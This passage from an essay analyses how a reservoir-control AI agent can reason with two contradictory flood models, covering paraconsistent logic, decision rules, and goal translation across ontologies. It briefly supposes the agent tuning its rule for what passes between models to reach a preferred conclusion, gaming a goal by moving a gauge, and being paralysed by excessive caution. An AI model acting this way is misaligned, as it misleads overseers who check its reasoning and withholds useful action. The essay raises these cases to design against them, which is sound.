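Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, gives the formal definition. Let C(i, n) be the contents of chunk i after n rounds, Cl(X) everything that follows from X by ordinary logic, and ρ(j, i) the set of statements that may pass from chunk j to chunk i. Chunk i starts as the closure, Cl, of its own premises, and then

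C(i, n+1) = Cl( C(i, n) ∪ ⋃ⱼ [ C(j, n) ∩ ρ(j, i) ] )

The symbol ∩ denotes the statements that two sets share, and ∪ combines sets. So in each round, chunk i gains the statements that have been derived in other chunks and are allowed to pass to it, along with everything that then follows.

Priest and Brown's first application was the early calculus of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz. Suppose one wants the slope of the curve y = x² at some point x. The old method increases x by a tiny amount dx, finds how much y increases, and divides the second increase by the first. In the first chunk, dx is not zero, so the division is legitimate:

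slope = ((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = (2x·dx + dx²) / dx = 2x + dx

The equation "slope = 2x + dx" then passes to a second chunk, in which dx is zero. There it becomes

slope = 2x

which is the right answer. At x = 3, for example, an increase of 0.01 gives a ratio of 6.01, and setting dx to zero gives 6. Doing the steps in the other order would not work, because setting dx to zero first turns the ratio into 0/0.

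This example depends mainly on the rule about what may pass between the chunks. The rule must let through an equation for the slope once dx no longer appears in a denominator, but block the statement "dx is not zero", which would contradict the second chunk.

Letting every statement pass that does not contradict the receiving chunk can bring back explosion, even if each chunk is consistent at the start. Brown and Priest (2015) show this in *Chunk and permeate II*. The first chunk contains "dx is not zero". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the first chunk implies "if dx is zero, then the slope is 7". That statement passes because it does not by itself contradict the second chunk's assumption that dx is zero. The second chunk then implies that the slope is 7, and by the same route that it is 8. At the reservoir, P implies that a flood is coming,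 and therefore also that if no flood is coming, opening every gate is harmless. If that statement passed to a chunk containing S's forecast, the agent could conclude that opening every gate is harmless.

### Berkeley's objection and the later calculus

In 1734 the Irish philosopher George Berkeley attacked this step in the calculus in *The Analyst*. He argued that, in general, anyone who replaces an assumption with a contrary one must also give up the results derived from the first. Mathematicians assumed that the increase in x was not zero, derived an expression they could not have obtained otherwise, then assumed that the increase was zero and kept the expression. He called this a way of arguing "such as would not be allowed of in Divinity". More broadly, he was criticizing mathematicians who rejected religious mysteries while accepting obscure ideas in their own subject.

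Berkeley did not dispute the theorems, but he objected that a true conclusion does not prove the reasoning behind it was sound, since false premises or a bad inference can also lead to a truth. He also warned that people who learn a successful method may mistake a useful rule for a true one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals* describes how nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced infinitesimals, their name for quantities like dx, with limits. The slope is then the number that the ratio 2x + dx approaches as dx gets closer to zero. The ratio differs from 2x by exactly dx, so to get within 0.001 of 2x, it is enough to choose a nonzero dx smaller than 0.001. Nobody has to suppose that dx is zero, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies.

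Abraham Robinson's non-standard analysis, from the 1960s, brought infinitesimals back without contradiction. In it, dx is a nonzero number smaller than every positive ordinary number. The slope is the ordinary number closest to 2x + dx, which is 2x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* notes that this closely parallels chunk and permeate. Robinson's theory takes the nearest ordinary number at the step where Priest and Brown move an equation to a chunk in which dx is zero. Some historians think Leibniz had a similar idea and dropped dx as negligible without equating it with zero, in which case his version of the calculus was never contradictory.

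The theory of limits also explains why the old method gave the right answer for x². As dx shrinks to zero, 2x + dx moves smoothly to 2x, so its value at zero is the value it was approaching. Without this explanation, it is hard to know where the method stops working. For example, the curve y = |x| is V-shaped, with its corner at x = 0. If the first chunk assumes that dx is positive, the ratio at the corner is dx/dx = 1, and the equation "slope = 1" satisfies the rule for passing. If the first chunk assumes that dx is negative, the result is −1. Both calculations are consistent throughout, but the curve has no single slope at its corner.

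### Bohr, Dirac and climate models

Brown and Priest's reconstruction of Bohr's atom puts the rules for permitted orbits and jumps in one chunk and classical electrodynamics in another. The frequency of the emitted light passes from the first chunk to the second, where classical theory is used to predict how the light behaves. For example, it predicts that a grating with 600 lines per millimetre will produce the first bright band of hydrogen's red line, at 656 nanometres, at an angle of about 23 degrees. The classical claim that orbiting electrons radiate never enters the first chunk, so the reconstruction does not predict that the atom collapses. Chunk and permeate explicitly lists which results may pass between chunks, whereas the physicists left those limits unwritten.

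Mortensen, Priest and Benham extended the method to Dirac's delta function in *Chunk and permeate III* (2014). A simplified version of the idea treats Dirac's spike at first as a rectangle with a small width w, height 1/w and therefore area 1, centred on x = 0. Suppose a physicist wants the integral of x² + 3 multiplied by this rectangle. With w not zero, the answer is

3 + w²/12

This result can pass to a chunk in which w is zero. There it becomes 3, the value of x² + 3 at x = 0, as Dirac intended. The statement that the height is 1/w must not pass to that chunk, because 1/w is undefined when w is zero.

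Here too, consistent theories came later. Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions treats delta as a rule that takes in a whole function and returns its value at zero, so there is no impossible spike. The lecture notes *The Dirac Delta Function* describe another solution, a measure that gives the value 1 to any set containing the chosen point and 0 to any other set. Mortensen and colleagues say that Schwartz's theory took 30 years to arrive and that its main drawback is its greater complexity.

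The case most like the reservoir comes from Brown's paper on climate science. Global climate models have too coarse a grid to predict, say, the largest flow that a particular dam must withstand, so climate scientists run a detailed regional model inside a global one. At regular intervals, the software overwrites the regional model's values near the edge of its area, using values from the global model. For example, the regional model might give 14°C for a cell near the edge, and the adjustment might replace this with 15°C, which contradicts the first value because both are for the same place and time.

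Brown describes the procedure with three chunks, one each for the global model, the regional model and the output. If the regional model takes n steps for each global step, the first n − 1 regional states pass straight to the output. The nth goes to the global chunk, which calculates the adjusted values and sends them back as the starting point for the next n steps. These values have a new label, n′, so the regional chunk can contain both 14°C and 15°C without contradiction.

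According to Brown, climate scientists are right not to worry about this inconsistency. The two models do not disagree about fundamental principles, and scientists understand the limits of each. The exchange also depends on whether a cell is near the edge, which is not in dispute, whereas P and S have no undisputed boundary.

### Whether the method justifies its results

In *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer (2017) argue that Priest and Brown's reconstruction of the calculus, which uses chunk and permeate, has conceptual and technical shortcomings. They also show that a different approach, which weakens the logic of "not", fails because it makes everything provable. They propose an adaptive logic in which statements pass between chunks on the assumption that this preserves consistency, so the designer does not have to settle every case beforehand.

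That is attractive for an agent that will meet situations its designers did not foresee, but consistency can't be the only test. "The slope is 2x + dx" and "if dx is zero, then the slope is 7" are each consistent with the second chunk, but for most values of x, adding both would make it inconsistent. Consistency gives no reason to prefer the first, which is the useful one, so choosing it requires another criterion.

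The other criticism comes from Chris Mortensen, one of the group that developed the method, who records his disagreement with Brown and Priest in a note to the paper on the delta function. Normally, people believe a conclusion because they believe all the premises that led to it. Someone who uses chunk and permeate never accepts all the premises together, so in Mortensen's view the method helps mathematicians discover results but does not justify those results. Mathematicians seem to have agreed, since they kept looking for a consistent theory of the delta function until they found one.

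Brown instead wants to explain how scientists got reliable results from inconsistent premises without being able to prove anything, and he thinks reliability is what matters when no adequate single model exists. In his view, people can have convincing evidence that a method is reliable before anyone has resolved its contradictions. For instance, Newton's successors could check a calculated slope against a ratio with a small dx.

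Mortensen is right that a result in pure mathematics needs a proof, but a flood forecast would not have one anyway. Berkeley told the mathematicians that if they defended their principles by the truth of their results, they would have to rely on induction instead of proof. The reservoir agent can accept this, because its confidence in P and S already rests on their past performance. But long records for P and for S do not show that a new rule for exchanging results between them is reliable, so the agent needs evidence about the combined method. Similarly, two accurate radii for a nucleus may give a poor estimate of its neutron skin if one is measured and the other calculated. The operator can test the rule by running the whole system on data from past nights before using it.

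### Deciding what may pass

Logic does not determine how to divide information into chunks or the rule for passing information between them. Brown says that no formal criterion identifies the right ones. Rescher similarly called the resolution of ambiguity "inevitably an extralogical matter". In the historical applications, logicians choose the chunks and the rule by looking at which inferences scientists made and which they refused to make. This works for describing Bohr's reasoning because his successful calculations are available as a guide, but the designers of a reservoir agent have no such guide for tonight's storm.

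Suppose one chunk holds P, another holds S, and an output chunk holds the operator's rules for the gates. If both forecasts of the river's peak may pass into the output chunk, it contains a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. If only S's forecast may pass, the output chunk is consistent, but the agent holds the water even on nights when the town is about to flood. A better rule might let P's estimate of how much more water the soil can hold pass every night, and let S's forecast pass only when the rainfall is within the range the operator has tested it on.

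This still doesn't settle what to do when rainfall forecasts fall on both sides of the tested limit. Say the tested range ends at 90 mm, and tonight's forecasts run from 70 to 120 mm. The designers could decide to leave out S's forecast if any rainfall forecast exceeds 90 mm. That will sometimes waste water. The people responsible for the dam should decide how much waste is acceptable in return for protecting the town, and they can do so more easily if the rule is a short written list than if it is part of a trained network.

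An agent could in principle learn what to let through by trying different rules on past nights and keeping those that led to good forecasts, much as physicists learned which classical results they could safely use in quantum calculations. This seems quite feasible for ordinary weather, with thousands of recorded nights, but it is harder for extreme storms. If the models produce 20 kinds of statement and the agent may admit or exclude each kind, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rules. Suppose the record contains five extreme storms, and a worthless rule has an even chance of giving the right warning for each. It would be right about all five with probability 1/32, so even if all the rules were worthless, about 33,000 would be expected to have a perfect record. The agent could not tell a good rule from these. The designers can reduce the problem by allowing only a few candidate rules,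 rejecting any that violate the water balance, and adding storms from similar rivers.

There is also a risk that the agent will learn to pass whatever leads to a conclusion it favours. Berkeley suspected Newton of something like this. If the sides of a rectangle, A and B, grow by small amounts a and b, its area grows by

(A + a)(B + b) − AB = aB + bA + ab

Newton wanted the answer aB + bA, without the last term. He got it by starting half an increase below A and B and ending half an increase above them:

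(A + a/2)(B + b/2) − (A − a/2)(B − b/2) = aB + bA

The algebra is correct, but Berkeley complained that the motive for this procedure was much easier to see than any legitimate reason for it. Newton's answer turned out to be right. An agent that adjusted its passing rule until the output favoured holding the water could produce equally correct steps, and an overseer who checked only the steps would find no fault. The operator can prevent this by letting the agent propose changes to the rule only between storms, and by testing each proposal on past floods that the agent did not use in developing it.

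## Rules for choosing an action when the models disagree

Even if its designers decide carefully what may pass between its models, the reservoir agent will sometimes have two conflicting forecasts and no good reason to discard either. It then needs a rule for choosing an action based on the losses under each model. Decision theory has several such rules, but they can lead to different choices.

### Three standard rules

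Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, set out three of the most common rules. In terms of losses, they are:

- Averaging: give each model a probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.
- Worst case: choose the action whose greatest loss is smallest.
- Minimax regret: choose the action whose greatest regret is smallest. An action's regret under a model is its loss minus the loss of the best action under that model.

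Suppose the agent gives P a probability of 0.1 and S a probability of 0.9. With the losses from the first section, each rule picks a different action, shown in bold:

| Action | Expected loss | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | **10** | 100 | 90 |
| Partial release | 12.5 | 35 | **25** |
| Full release | 28 | **30** | 30 |

If P is right, a full release is best, with a loss of 10, so holding has a regret of 90 and a partial release has a regret of 25. If S is right, holding is best, with no loss, so the regret of each release equals its loss.

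If an agent is allowed to pick its rule after seeing the forecasts, it can therefore justify any of the three actions, just as it could by picking between P and S. The operator has to choose the rule in advance, and each rule has a weakness.

The action that averaging selects depends on the probabilities assigned to the models. With these losses, the agent holds the water if P's probability is below about 0.13, makes a partial release if it is between 0.13 and 0.44, and makes a full release if it is above 0.44. The record of extreme storms is too short to distinguish 0.10 from 0.15, but the agent would hold the water at 0.10 and make a partial release at 0.15.

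The worst-case rule has the opposite problem because it doesn't use probabilities. An agent following it would choose a full release even if P had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

The choice under minimax regret depends on which other actions are on the list. Suppose the engineers add an emergency drawdown, which would prevent all losses if P is right but waste 60 units of water if S is right. The lowest possible loss under P falls from 10 to 0, so the greatest regret of a partial release rises to 35, while that of a full release stays at 30. Adding the drawdown therefore makes the agent switch from a partial to a full release, even though it does not choose the drawdown. Anyone who can edit the list of options can influence the choice.

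### A test that separates the models

Now suppose the agent can run a soil test that adds 2 to its loss and shows which model is right. If the test supports P, the agent makes a full release and loses 12 in total. If it supports S, the agent holds the water and loses only 2. Testing first has an expected loss of 3, a greatest loss of 12 and a greatest regret of 2. Each figure is lower than that of any other action, so the agent should test first whichever of the three rules it uses.

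The test would be worth running even if it reduced the payoff by much more, up to 9 under averaging, 20 under the worst-case rule and 25 under minimax regret. This is a strong reason to look for such a test before debating which rule to use, but it depends on three conditions.

There must be a test the agent can run now that will show which forecast is right. S has no term for soil moisture, so a soil reading settles the dispute only if the state of the soil determines whether tonight's rain will cause a flood.

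The test also has to be reliable. If the agent averages across the models and follows the test's result, running the test is the better choice only when the result is wrong less than about 19% of the time. Under a worst-case rule that counts a wrong result as possible, the agent would skip the test, because a wrong result could lead it to hold the water through a flood and lose 102.

Finally, the test result has to arrive in time. Suppose it takes three hours, by which time a full release can reduce the loss from a flood only to 60. Testing first now results in a loss of 62 if P is right and 2 if S is right. Its expected loss is 8, so averaging still selects it. But its greatest loss is 62 and its greatest regret is 52, so the worst-case rule again selects a full release, and minimax regret again selects a partial one. An operator can avoid much of this problem by installing soil probes before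 the storm season.

### Averaging when every model is false

The usual way to set the probabilities is Bayesian model averaging. The agent gives each model a starting probability, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicts the data, and weights the forecasts by the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the formula as

P(y | E) = Σᵢ P(y | Mᵢ, E) × P(Mᵢ | E)

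where y is the outcome to be predicted, E the evidence so far and M₁, M₂ and so on the models. As *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) points out, the method implicitly assumes that the data came from exactly one of the models. If that is true, the correct model's probability approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. But probably neither P nor S is correct.

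Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show what can then happen with a very simple example. A coin is fair, but the only two models under consideration give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, and each starts with a probability of one half. After n tosses with x heads, the probability of the 0.4 model divided by that of the 0.6 model is

(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n)

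Suppose an agent starts with equal probability on two models of a fair coin, one that puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and one that puts it at 0.6. The models are equally wrong, but after 1,000 tosses, one of them will have a probability above 99% in about 73% of cases. This happens whenever the number of heads falls outside the range 495 to 505. With 510 heads, for example, the 0.6 model gets 99.97%, and with 490 heads the 0.4 model does. More data makes the problem worse. With a million tosses, one model ends up above 99% in more than 99% of cases.

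Making one model slightly better doesn't quickly solve the problem. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with one of 0.42, the 0.6 model still got over 99% in nearly 15% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, although it was further from the truth. They conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable. This happened when the models were wrong in opposite directions but not when both were wrong in the same direction. P and S could easily have this problem if P tends to predict too much water and S too little.

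According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), when several false models fit equally well, the one with the highest probability may also keep changing forever.

In the coin example, the 0.6 model predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 510 heads is almost six standard deviations too few. The 0.4 model fits even worse. Bayesian averaging compares the models only with each other, so it gives the 0.6 model 99.97% even though both fit badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends that AI systems doing research also keep evidence that a model is inadequate in absolute terms. An overseer of the reservoir could likewise check how often each model's past forecasts missed by much more than its stated margin of error.

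Stacking is another way to set the weights. For each past observation, the agent fits the models to all the other data and records how well each predicts the one left out. It then chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast predict the omitted observations best. The agent doesn't have to assume that any model is true, because the weights aren't probabilities of truth. For the coin with 510 heads, stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.55 and the other 0.45. The combined forecast is a 51% chance of heads, whereas Bayesian averaging predicts almost 60%.

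Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, compared Bayesian averaging with stacking on statistical models written by a language model. It wrote 250 candidates from a description of each of three tasks, which were to predict a US county's expected annual losses from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. The researchers fitted the candidates that worked to data from 20 counties. Bayesian averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one model in every task. Stacking split the weight for floods 59% to 41% between two models, and for hurricanes it put almost all the weight on two models other than the one Bayesian averaging favoured.

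The two methods scored about equally well on ten further counties per task, so the experiment does not show that stacking predicts better. But it suggests that near-certainty about one model was unjustified, since quite different weights predicted about as well.

Stacking has a drawback at the reservoir that doesn't appear in the coin example. Most nights in the record have ordinary weather, so a single set of weights would mostly reflect S's advantage on those nights. Setting different weights for different conditions would again require data on extreme storms, and the record has too few of them.

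### Allowing for errors outside the models

Even good weights only combine the forecasts that the agent already has. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for someone who takes a set of models seriously but fears that none is correct. It values an act f by

V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

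Q is the set of models, and p can be any probability distribution over what might happen. The penalty c(p, q) is zero when p equals the model q and positive otherwise. In effect, the rule evaluates an act by the distribution that would make it turn out worst, but discounts distributions far from every model. The distributions outside Q have no scientific theory behind them and serve as what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt" around the models.

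A common choice of penalty is λ times the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a flood with probability p in place of a model's q, the relative entropy is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The number λ is the penalty weight. A high value means that the agent trusts its models, and a low value means that it fears they are wrong. With this penalty, one doesn't have to search through all the distributions, because the score of an action under a single model, expressed as a loss, is

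λ × ln( expected value of e^(loss/λ) under the model )

Suppose the agent uses only S, which gives a flood a probability of 0.05, and sets λ to 20. The table also shows the flood probability in the worst distribution that the search finds.

| Action | Expected loss under S | Flood probability after the search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 5 | 0.89 | 42.5 |
| Partial release | 11.25 | 0.16 | 12.3 |
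| Full release | 29 | 0.02 | 29.4 |

The agent holds the water if it trusts S completely, but makes a partial release if it allows for errors in S. For holding, the search raises the flood probability from S's 0.05 to 0.89, which gives an expected loss of 88.7, and then deducts a penalty of 46.2 because 0.89 is so far from 0.05. A partial release scores much better because a flood would then do less harm. For a full release, the search lowers the flood probability, since the harm comes from releasing water unnecessarily.

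The agent's action depends heavily on the penalty weight, λ. In this example, the agent holds the water if λ is above about 61, makes a partial release if it is between about 1.7 and 61, and makes a full release if it is lower. The operator therefore decides how cautious the agent is by choosing λ, and should choose it before the storm for the same reason that the probabilities used in averaging should be set in advance.

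The rule is meant for people who distrust their models, but it does not protect against an outcome that a model rules out completely. Under a relative-entropy penalty, any distribution that allows such an outcome is infinitely far from that model. If S gave a flood a probability of exactly zero, holding would score 0 however small λ was. The operator could prevent this by setting a small minimum probability of a flood in every model.

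Adding P to the set also helps, because each action then gets the worse of its scores under the two models. If P gives a flood a probability of 0.9, holding scores 97.9, a partial release 33.5 and a full release 29.4, so the agent makes a full release, as it would under the ordinary worst-case rule. When λ is infinite, the penalty rules out everything except the models in the set, and the criterion becomes the worst-case rule applied to expected losses.

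Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes a less extreme version that treats the fear that every model is wrong separately from the attitude to disagreement among them. The agent calculates the same protected score for each model but need not use the worst one. For example, the reservoir agent could average the scores, with a weight of 0.1 on P. Holding would then score 48.0, a partial release 14.5 and a full release 27.7, so the agent would make a partial release. This may suit the reservoir better, since it protects against errors in both models without always following the more pessimistic one.

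Formenti mainly studies games in which players see only part of what their opponents did. A player's wrong belief can then persist indefinitely, because the player's own choices never produce the evidence against it. The reservoir agent faces a mild form of this problem. If it always releases water before a doubtful storm, it never observes what would have happened with the gates closed, and must estimate that using the same models that disagree. Formenti shows that more informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that such beliefs can sustain.

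Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, examines when the fear that a model is misspecified should change a decision. In one example, a regulator must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States using a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The drug's effect may differ elsewhere, and the regulator has no basis for judging by how much. Adusumilli proves that, for estimating a quantity or choosing a treatment from a large sample, the best procedure is the one that would be best if the model were correct, however wrong the model might be. This is because the feared errors lie equally on both sides of the model and the loss treats both sides alike, so hedging against one kind of error leaves the regulator more exposed to the other.

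The losses at the reservoir are far from symmetrical, so this result doesn't apply to the decision about the gates. It might apply to an earlier step, such as estimating how much more water the soil can hold. The agent could make that estimate in the ordinary way and be cautious only when it chooses an action.

In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) extend the penalty approach to partly trusted models. A researcher can accept some of a model's implications as fixed constraints and apply the penalty to the rest. For instance, an operator might trust P's estimate of average runoff but not its estimate of how runoff varies between storms. They also criticize economists who build a complete model but, fearing it is wrong, estimate its parameters from only a few of its implications. This discards useful information unless the fear is extreme. An agent that ignores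 a model as soon as it finds a fault may lose useful information in the same way.

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) separates how uncertain the decision-maker is between models, how much they dislike that uncertainty, and how much they fear that all the models are wrong. An overseer could use this to find out why an agent is cautious. An agent that releases water because P and S disagree needs a better way to choose between them, but if it does so because it distrusts both, it needs a better model.

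### Learning which model to trust

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times can learn from the results which model to follow. Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice, with the models as the experts. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes a version in which the agent follows one expert in each round, then sees the loss it would have had from following each of them. In this setting, regret means the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best over all the rounds.

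A standard method gives each expert a weight proportional to

e^(−η × the expert's total loss so far)

and follows an expert chosen at random with these weights. The number η controls how quickly the agent abandons an expert that does badly. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the classic guarantee, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi proved in 2006. For N experts, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1,

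expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The bound on the right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). For two models and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round. The agent does almost as well as if it had known from the start which model would have the better record.

The regret guarantee holds even if neither model is true. It covers any sequence of losses, including one chosen to mislead the agent, which makes the method more suitable than Bayesian averaging when all the models may be false. Some regret is unavoidable, however. If every expert's losses were decided by coin tosses, one expert would still come out ahead by luck, and the agent could not have known which.

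The guarantee is much weaker for the reservoir than it looks. Losses there run up to 100, the loss from holding the water through a flood, so applying the bound means dividing them by 100. A regret of 18.6 is then 1,860 in the original units. An agent could let the town flood 18 times in 1,000 nights, when the better model would have prevented every flood, and still satisfy the guarantee.

Learning separately about extreme storms doesn't help much. For five storms, the bound is about 1.3, or 26 per storm in the original units, and the best and worst actions in a flood differ by only 90. Matching the best single model is also a low standard if both models do badly in the same storm.

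More fundamentally, the method requires the agent to learn from its losses, which works only if it can recover from them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No method of learning can guarantee a good result, because the agent finds out only by making a choice it can't undo.

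Some definitions of regret don't count this failure. If regret compares the agent only with what it could still have achieved from its present position, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. If a flood destroys the dam, low regret on later nights does not make up for the loss.

### Whether caution paralyses the agent

Any action can go wrong, so an agent that guards against every possible error might never do anything useful. It might hold the water every night, keep ordering tests, or call an engineer about every decision.

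But doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice. At the reservoir, leaving the gates closed risks the greatest loss. The criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues relies on an axiom called caution, under which the decision-maker takes a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless every model supports the uncertain one. A sure outcome has the same consequences whatever happens, so holding the water doesn't qualify. An operator can avoid much confusion by including inaction in the loss table alongside the other actions.

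Excessive caution can cause large losses. Suppose P and S disagree in the same way on 1,000 nights, and P is right on ten of them. Holding the water every time would give a total loss of 1,000, compared with 10,250 for a partial release and 29,800 for a full release. The worst-case rule picks the full release every time, so its loss is almost thirty times that of holding. This might still be the right policy if the ten floods would kill people or break the dam. But the table should then give a flood a loss much greater than 100, so that the people responsible can see what the extra losses are meant to prevent.

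*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how demanding a formal guarantee can be. It bounds the probability that an action causes harm, using the theories that remain plausible. Let δ be the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound is the largest value, among the candidate theories, of

(current probability of the theory × probability of harm under it) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

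Suppose the true theory is one of the candidates and started with a probability of 0.5, and δ is 0.05. If P now has a probability of 0.1 and gives a flood a 90% chance, the upper bound on the chance of a flood from holding the water is 3.6, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, P's probability would have to fall below about 1 in 3,600, and S would also have to give a flood almost no chance. An agent that needed this guarantee would rarely hold the water. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate theories is true.

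A better reply to the objection is to treat caution as a matter of degree. Blesch and Eisenhauer argue that a stronger guarantee for the worst case generally means worse performance in other cases, and they compare decision rules over the full range of possible truths to find the right balance. In one of their examples, someone draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each back, and guesses what share of the urn's balls are black, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The guess is a weighted average of the sample's share and one half, the safe middle value.

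The best weight on the sample is 0.96 if all true shares are equally likely and 0.88 if only the worst case matters. Someone who sees 10 black balls, or 20% of the sample, would guess 21% under averaging and 24% under the worst-case rule, so even extreme caution changes the guess by only three percentage points. The difference is much larger at the reservoir because the losses there are so unequal and there are only three actions to choose from.

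The penalty weight λ adjusts caution in a similar way, and the confidence approach, described in a later section, relates caution to how much is at stake. Another test is worthwhile only if it could change the action and its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

An agent can also learn to ask for help less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for advice or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But they also show that if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, an agent can learn it safely while asking less and less often. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that have to earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those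 it knows, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over a long enough period, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks fall towards zero.

The period may have to be very long. For situations described by n numbers, the bound on the shortfall over T decisions grows roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For 1,000 decisions, that is about 180 with one number and about 730 with ten, which a description of a storm could easily need. A bound of 730 is not far from making no progress. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the comparison between them is meaningful.

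The mentor also has to know what to do. A hydrologist may never have seen a storm like tonight's either, and may rely on P and S for an opinion. The agent would then do better to ask for an independent measurement, such as an upstream gauge reading. Still, calls about record storms would be rare, so an operator can reasonably have someone available to answer them.

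## Goals that must carry over from one model to another

The loss table relies on the assumption that losses under P and S measure the same thing. This is reasonable for floods, because both models predict the river's level. But suppose the operator also wants the agent to keep the reservoir's earth banks from becoming saturated, since saturated banks can slip. Only P has a term for soil moisture, so the agent can't score any action against this goal when it plans with S.

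An ontological shift, a change in the ontology an agent uses, can leave a goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example from physics. An agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its new model is more accurate, but the agent no longer knows which of the model's states satisfy the goal.

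One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal entirely by the agent's inputs, such as gauge readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change something in the world, and an input is only a proxy for that. An agent whose goal was a low gauge reading could achieve it by moving the gauge.

### De Blanc's translation between models

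De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have the same actions and observations, but different states. The agent's utility function U gives a value to every state of O₀, and the task is to find values for the states of O₁.

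1. Define a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀. It can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds to either of two old ones with probability one half each.
2. Define a second map, φ⁻¹, from O₀ back to O₁. Despite its name, it need not exactly reverse the first.
3. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The observations should match too.
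4. Give each new state j the average value of the old states it corresponds to: U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) × U(i).

De Blanc measures the mismatch in step 3 by relative entropy, written D, and chooses the maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

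In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times from random starting points, and the best result matched the squares as follows. The last column shows what would happen if the goal were instead to stand on the second of the four old squares.

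| New square | Matching old square | Value, if the goal is the right end | Value, if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. The other goal becomes vague, because the new middle square has no clear counterpart.

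The match is also imperfect for predictions. An agent on new square 5 that steps left arrives on square 4. If it predicts this step through the old model, it gives square 4 a probability of only 0.715 and square 3 most of the rest. This adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total mismatch.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models of this type and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous quantities, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors change. A river model would raise the first two problems.

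The method also relies on the two models being similar, which de Blanc expects because both describe the same reality. Contradictory models can make it fail even when they use the same words, because it can't distinguish a difference in vocabulary from a disagreement about the world. Suppose P and S both have the states "storm", "flood" and "no flood", and a storm leads to a flood with probability 1 in P and 0 in S. The obvious translation matches states that have the same name, but its mismatch is infinite because an outcome that is certain in P is impossible in S. A blurred map, on which "flood" in one model is partly "no flood" in the other, has a finite mismatch, so the method would choose something like that instead. The agent could then assign floods a smaller loss than the operator specified.

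### Agents that keep their first ontology

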